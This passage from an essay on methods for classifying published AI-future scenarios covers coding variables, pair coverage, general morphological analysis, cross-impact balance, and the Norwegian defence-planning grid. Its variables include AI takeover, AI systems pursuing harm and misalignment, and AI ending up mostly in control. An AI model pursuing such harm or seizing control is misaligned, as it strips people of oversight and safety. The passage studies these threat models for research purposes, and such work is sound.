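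Other variables, notably "decisive or accumulative" and the MIT variable Entity, need to be split because they combine several questions. The table shows one way to make these changes and add variables for good and mixed outcomes.

| Variable | Values | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| People's part in the main danger | None; harm they did not foresee; harm they foresaw but did not want; harm they intended | MIT Entity and Intent, TASRA |
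| AI systems' part in the main danger | None; harm as a side effect; harm they pursued | MIT Entity and Intent |
| Organisations behind the technology | One; several | TASRA |
| AI progress | Fast; slow; stops | Takeover grid |
| AI systems with decisive power | None; one; several | Takeover grid |
| Course of the harm | No major harm; abrupt; gradual | Decisive or accumulative |
| People at the end | Better off; about the same; worse off; extinct | New |
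| Control at the end | Mostly human; shared; mostly AI | New |
| Who gains from AI during the story | Most people; a minority; nobody | New |
| Effect of government action on the danger | Reduces it; none; increases it | New |

The two endings of *AI 2027* have almost the same codes in the older schemes, but in the combined scheme they differ on at least four variables: the course of the harm, people's condition, control, and the effect of government action. The combined scheme leaves out the distinction between inner and outer misalignment because texts so often fail to make it, but someone studying alignment techniques would want to restore it.

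The scheme also needs a rule for details that a scenario leaves out. A reasonable rule is to assign a value only if the text states it or if every other value would contradict the text, and to code everything else as "Not stated". For example, the outline of the lasting social halt doesn't describe everyday life after the ban. A coder who assumed that people end up about as well off as before would be adding a detail that isn't in the outline.

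### Counting pairs instead of cells

These repairs make the grid 27 times as large. The ten variables produce 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 69,984 cells, and 60 scenarios could fill less than 0.1% of them.

Checking pairs of values is more practical. The eight original variables have 3, 3, 3, 6, 2, 2, 2 and 2 values, which add up to 23. The sum of their squares is 79, so the number of pairs that take their values from two different variables is

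(23² − 79) / 2 = 225.

A scenario with a value on all eight variables covers 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 of these pairs. Incomplete scenarios also count, which is a big advantage. The lasting social halt, for example, has a value on only two variables but still contributes one pair. The six coded scenarios fill only one of the 2,592 cells, but together they cover 63 of the 225 pairs, or 28%.

The number of pairs also grows slowly. The ten-variable scheme has 431 pairs, less than twice as many as the original eight-variable scheme. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, explains that each new variable multiplies the number of combinations, while the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of variables. An analyst can therefore check a grid of 100,000 combinations with a few hundred judgements about pairs.

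Checking only pairs of values can miss a gap that involves three. The takeover grid has one empty cell, but any two of that cell's values occur together in some story. All 12 pairs in the grid are therefore covered, and a coder who looked only at pairs would find nothing missing. Pairs are best for finding broad omissions. A coder can then examine combinations of three for the few variables that matter most.

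### How many cells stay empty by chance

Some cells will be empty even if authors have no blind spots. Suppose a scenario is equally likely to land in any of *N* cells. It misses a particular cell with probability 1 − 1/*N*, and *n* independent scenarios all miss it with probability (1 − 1/*N*)ⁿ. The expected number of empty cells is therefore

*N*(1 − 1/*N*)ⁿ.

If nine scenarios were placed at random in eight cells, the expected number of empty cells would be 8 × (7/8)⁹, or about 2.4. The takeover stories take up nine places across the eight cells and leave only one cell empty. The comparison is rough, since two of the stories take up two places each, but it gives no reason to think that authors avoided the empty cell.

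For 2,592 cells and 60 scenarios, the formula gives about 2,533 empty cells. The smallest possible number is 2,532, so we would learn almost nothing about the authors by counting empty cells. Pairs of values are much more informative. If 60 scenarios had a value on every variable and all values were equally likely, we would expect about two of the 225 pairs to be uncovered by chance, so ten or twenty would need another explanation.

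The formula assumes that all cells are equally likely, which is unrealistic. In the MIT repository, two of the 27 causal cells hold 32% of the entries. An uneven spread leaves more cells empty on average, so the formula gives a minimum for the expected number of empty cells. If one of the eight cells attracted half of all scenarios and the other seven shared the rest equally, nine scenarios would leave about 3.6 cells empty instead of 2.4. Borrowing between authors has a similar effect, because 60 scenarios that share a few plots amount to fewer than 60 independent ones.

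### General morphological analysis

A coder can remove some empty cells before interpreting the rest. General morphological analysis, which the Swiss-American astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed, is a method for doing this. Johansen (2018), in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, describes it in five steps:

1. State the problem as exactly as possible.
2. Choose the variables, and give each a set of values that covers every case without overlapping.
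3. Set out the grid of all combinations.
4. Remove the combinations that are inconsistent.
5. Examine the rest and select the useful ones.

In the fourth step, the cross-consistency assessment, analysts decide whether each pair of values can coexist. If a pair can't, they remove every combination that contains it. In the ten-variable scheme, for example, people can't be both extinct and mostly in control at the end. Ruling out that pair removes 69,984 / (4 × 3) = 5,832 cells.

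Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for rejecting a pair. The first is logical. In a study of Swedish bomb shelters, building only in the largest cities contradicted a policy of giving everyone shelter of the same quality. The second is empirical. Analysts in Japan ruled out preventing earthquakes because nobody yet knows how. The third is normative. Swedish fire chiefs rejected giving rescue services specialised equipment without the training to use it, although this was possible. Someone mapping AI futures should use only the first two reasons, because an appalling future can still be possible.

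Johansen's own application was a defence study of threats to Norway. He and a small group of experts chose four variables: the actor, its goal, its method and its means. These had 4, 4, 8 and 6 values, which made 768 combinations but only 176 pairs of values. After the group had judged every pair, 12 combinations remained. Johansen then merged them into six classes of scenario: strategic attack, limited attack, coercive diplomacy, terrorist attack, criminality and peacetime military operations.

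A few judgements eliminated many of the combinations. Johansen rejected the pair "state" and "military control over the entire territory" because only Russia might have a motive, and he considered such an operation beyond its military capacity for the foreseeable future. He also reasoned that an attacker could not change Norway's regime without controlling the whole country. Together, these judgements removed every combination with regime change as the goal, or 192 of the 768. A quarter of the grid therefore depended on an assessment of Russia's military, and Johansen sensibly recommends testing how the results change if analysts judge a pair differently.

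Empirical judgements are risky because people often mistake the unfamiliar for the impossible. *Scenarioklasser for forsvarsplanlegging* (Johansen, 2022), a revision of the Norwegian scenarios, gives the example of the German offensive through the Ardennes in May 1940, which planners had dismissed because they thought the terrain unsuitable for mechanised forces. Ritchey uses an intermediate grade for pairs that are possible but unlikely, and a scenario coder should do the same and keep those cells. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) also advises analysts to keep an open mind about combinations that seem implausible at first.

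Analysts can also delete too much by counting the same conflict twice. Ritchey's rule is to reject a pair of values only if the two conflict directly. When government action seems unable to reduce the danger in a story where harm arrives abruptly, the reason is usually that AI progress is too fast for governments to act in time. The direct conflict is then between government action and fast progress. Deleting the pair "abrupt" and "reduces it" as well would exclude a story in which slow progress leads to a sudden disaster that governments had prepared for.

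A typical assessment removes 90% to 99% of the combinations, but we shouldn't expect it to remove as many for AI. Ritchey finds that models of the long-term future often keep a large share of their combinations, because we can't confidently rule out many developments that far ahead. Even a 99% reduction would leave about 700 cells in the ten-variable scheme, more than ten times as many as 60 scenarios could fill.

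The AI study by Kilian and colleagues includes a cross-consistency assessment, but it is unclear how many impossible combinations this removed. They report 1,120 pairs after controlling for redundancy and inconsistency. But the 46 values in their calculation give only 981 pairs of values from different variables, so their total must include something else, perhaps pairs from the same variable. They also acknowledge that some of their variables are not mutually exclusive. A coder who borrows their variables should judge the pairs again.

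### Cross-impact balance

Morphological analysis records only whether two values can coexist. Cross-impact balance also records whether one makes the other more likely. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* traces the method to a 2006 paper by Weimer-Jehle. Analysts list the variables and their possible states, then score how strongly each state promotes or inhibits every state of the other variables.

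Suppose a model has three variables: competition between AI companies, the frequency of accidents, and regulation. The invented scores below show how competition and accident frequency affect regulation.

| Influence | On strict regulation | On loose regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong competition | −2 | +2 |
| Frequent accidents | +3 | −3 |
| Rare accidents | −1 | +1 |

With strong competition and frequent accidents, strict regulation scores −2 + 3 = +1 and loose regulation scores −1, so strict regulation fits better. If accidents are rare instead, strict regulation scores −3 and loose regulation scores +3. A future with strong competition, rare accidents and strict regulation is therefore inconsistent, although no two of its values contradict each other. The analyst repeats the calculation for competition and accidents, and accepts a combination only if no variable has another value that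 scores higher.

Cross-impact balance comes from ZIRIUS, a research centre at the University of Stuttgart, whose *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* lists energy, climate and sustainability as the method's typical fields. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* is a close precedent for coding published AI scenarios. It applies the method to the widely used emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scores their internal consistency, and addresses the worry that scenario writers may have left out important kinds of future. The method can also construct a very large number of other combinations, so researchers can compare the published scenarios with consistent futures that nobody wrote up.

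The extra information takes a lot of work to produce. Each pair needs a score for influence in each direction, so the 431 pairs in the ten-variable scheme would need 862 scores, many of them guesses about technologies that don't exist yet. The method also gives better scores to stable futures, while some of the most important AI scenarios describe a world that is changing too quickly to settle. A poor score is therefore a reason to ask what could hold the combination together rather than to delete it. Abdelwahed and colleagues add that both methods produce an end state without the events that lead to it, which Polyscene is designed to supply.

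### What an empty cell can mean

An empty cell has at least five possible explanations, which coders can check in the following order. The examples use partial combinations because 69,984 cells are too many to go through one at a time.

1. *The combination is impossible.* No story can end with people extinct and mostly in control. The coder deletes the cell and writes down the reason, so that others can challenge it.
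2. *The distinction is irrelevant.* Suppose AI progress stops before anyone comes to harm, and the collection includes such a story with several organisations behind the technology but none with only one. The scheme records the number of organisations to show who was responsible for a danger. There was hardly any danger in this case, so a second story would add little.
3. *A residual code hides the story.* In the original takeover grid, a collection whose only fast, unipolar story was the race ending of *AI 2027* would seem to have no fast, unipolar stories at all, because its misalignment code, "Other: both", keeps it out of both cells. Coders should therefore reread everything under "Other" and "Not stated" before they call a cell empty.
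4. *The story exists but the collection lacks it.* Someone who had gathered only the seven takeover stories would find none in which AI progress stops and government action reduces the danger. Cappelen and colleagues have published one, the lasting social halt. This is a gap in the collection, but the remedy is to find the text, not to write a new one. It is worth searching fiction, workshop reports and work in other languages, which academic reviews often exclude.
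5. *The gap is real.* A likely candidate is a future in which harm builds up gradually, governments notice in time, and their response works. In MISTER, "Production Web" and WFLL 1, harm builds up and nobody manages to reverse it. Success is clearly possible, since governments did agree to phase out the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. It is also relevant, because Kasirzadeh's proposals for monitoring accumulative risks depend on somebody acting on the warnings. If a wider search found no such story, someone should write it.

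Anyone who calls an empty cell a real gap should be able to sketch how the future it describes could come about and name a decision that a scenario about it would inform. Many cells will fail this test even though the futures they describe are possible, and leaving them empty does no harm.

### The dimension nobody thought of

A more basic objection is that a fixed grid can't reveal a dimension that nobody thought to include. Johansen concedes in his 2018 paper that we can't rule out scenarios outside the grid, but he considers this normal in science, where new evidence can always overturn a result.

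The Norwegian grid shows how serious the problem can be. The original 2006 version did well at first. Russia's war against Georgia in 2008 fitted the class "strategic attack", and the 2011 terrorist attacks in Norway matched one of the 12 surviving combinations. Reviewers in 2014 proposed some new scenarios but saw no need to change the grid itself. Then Russia began its operation in Crimea, which did not fit well anywhere in the grid. It was unclear at first who was acting, what they wanted, or whether this was a military attack at all, since there was no open fighting and the soldiers might have been regular troops or civilians in uniform.

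The next review, in 2018, added a class called "subversion". Johansen later found this class unsatisfactory because it was defined by the attacker's goal, which almost any method could serve. His 2022 revision returned to the grid, adding values such as cyber operations, the manipulation of public opinion, and irregular forces (including disguised soldiers), and merging three kinds of non-state actor into one. The number of combinations fell from 768 to 324, but the number that passed the consistency assessment rose from 12 to 32, and these formed nine classes.

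Johansen also considered adding variables for whether an operation is open or covert and for what it targets. He rejected the target variable because it overlapped with the method. He rejected the open-or-covert variable because it would add more complexity than information, and the value for irregular forces could capture much of the same difference. The case supports periodic revision, but the revision added values to existing variables instead of a new dimension. It also came late, because the problem became clear only after the events in Crimea.

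AI researchers need to correct their categories before a catastrophe happens, and they can look in the texts for signs that the categories are wrong. One sign is that a growing number of stories coded as "Other" have something in common. Another is that two stories with the same codes need completely different responses. Ritchey similarly advises analysts to split a value that hides important differences and to merge neighbouring values that they always judge the same way. After each change, coders have to recode the earlier texts, or the new value will seem to appear only in recent scenarios.

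These signs work only if at least one text departs from the usual assumptions. If every author assumed that today's countries will still exist in 2100, no story would be coded "Other" for departing from that assumption, and no two stories would differ on it. Coders need outside material to notice such an assumption. They could ask historians which features of today's world have proved temporary in the past, or try to code a past upheaval, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, and see which parts the scheme can't record.
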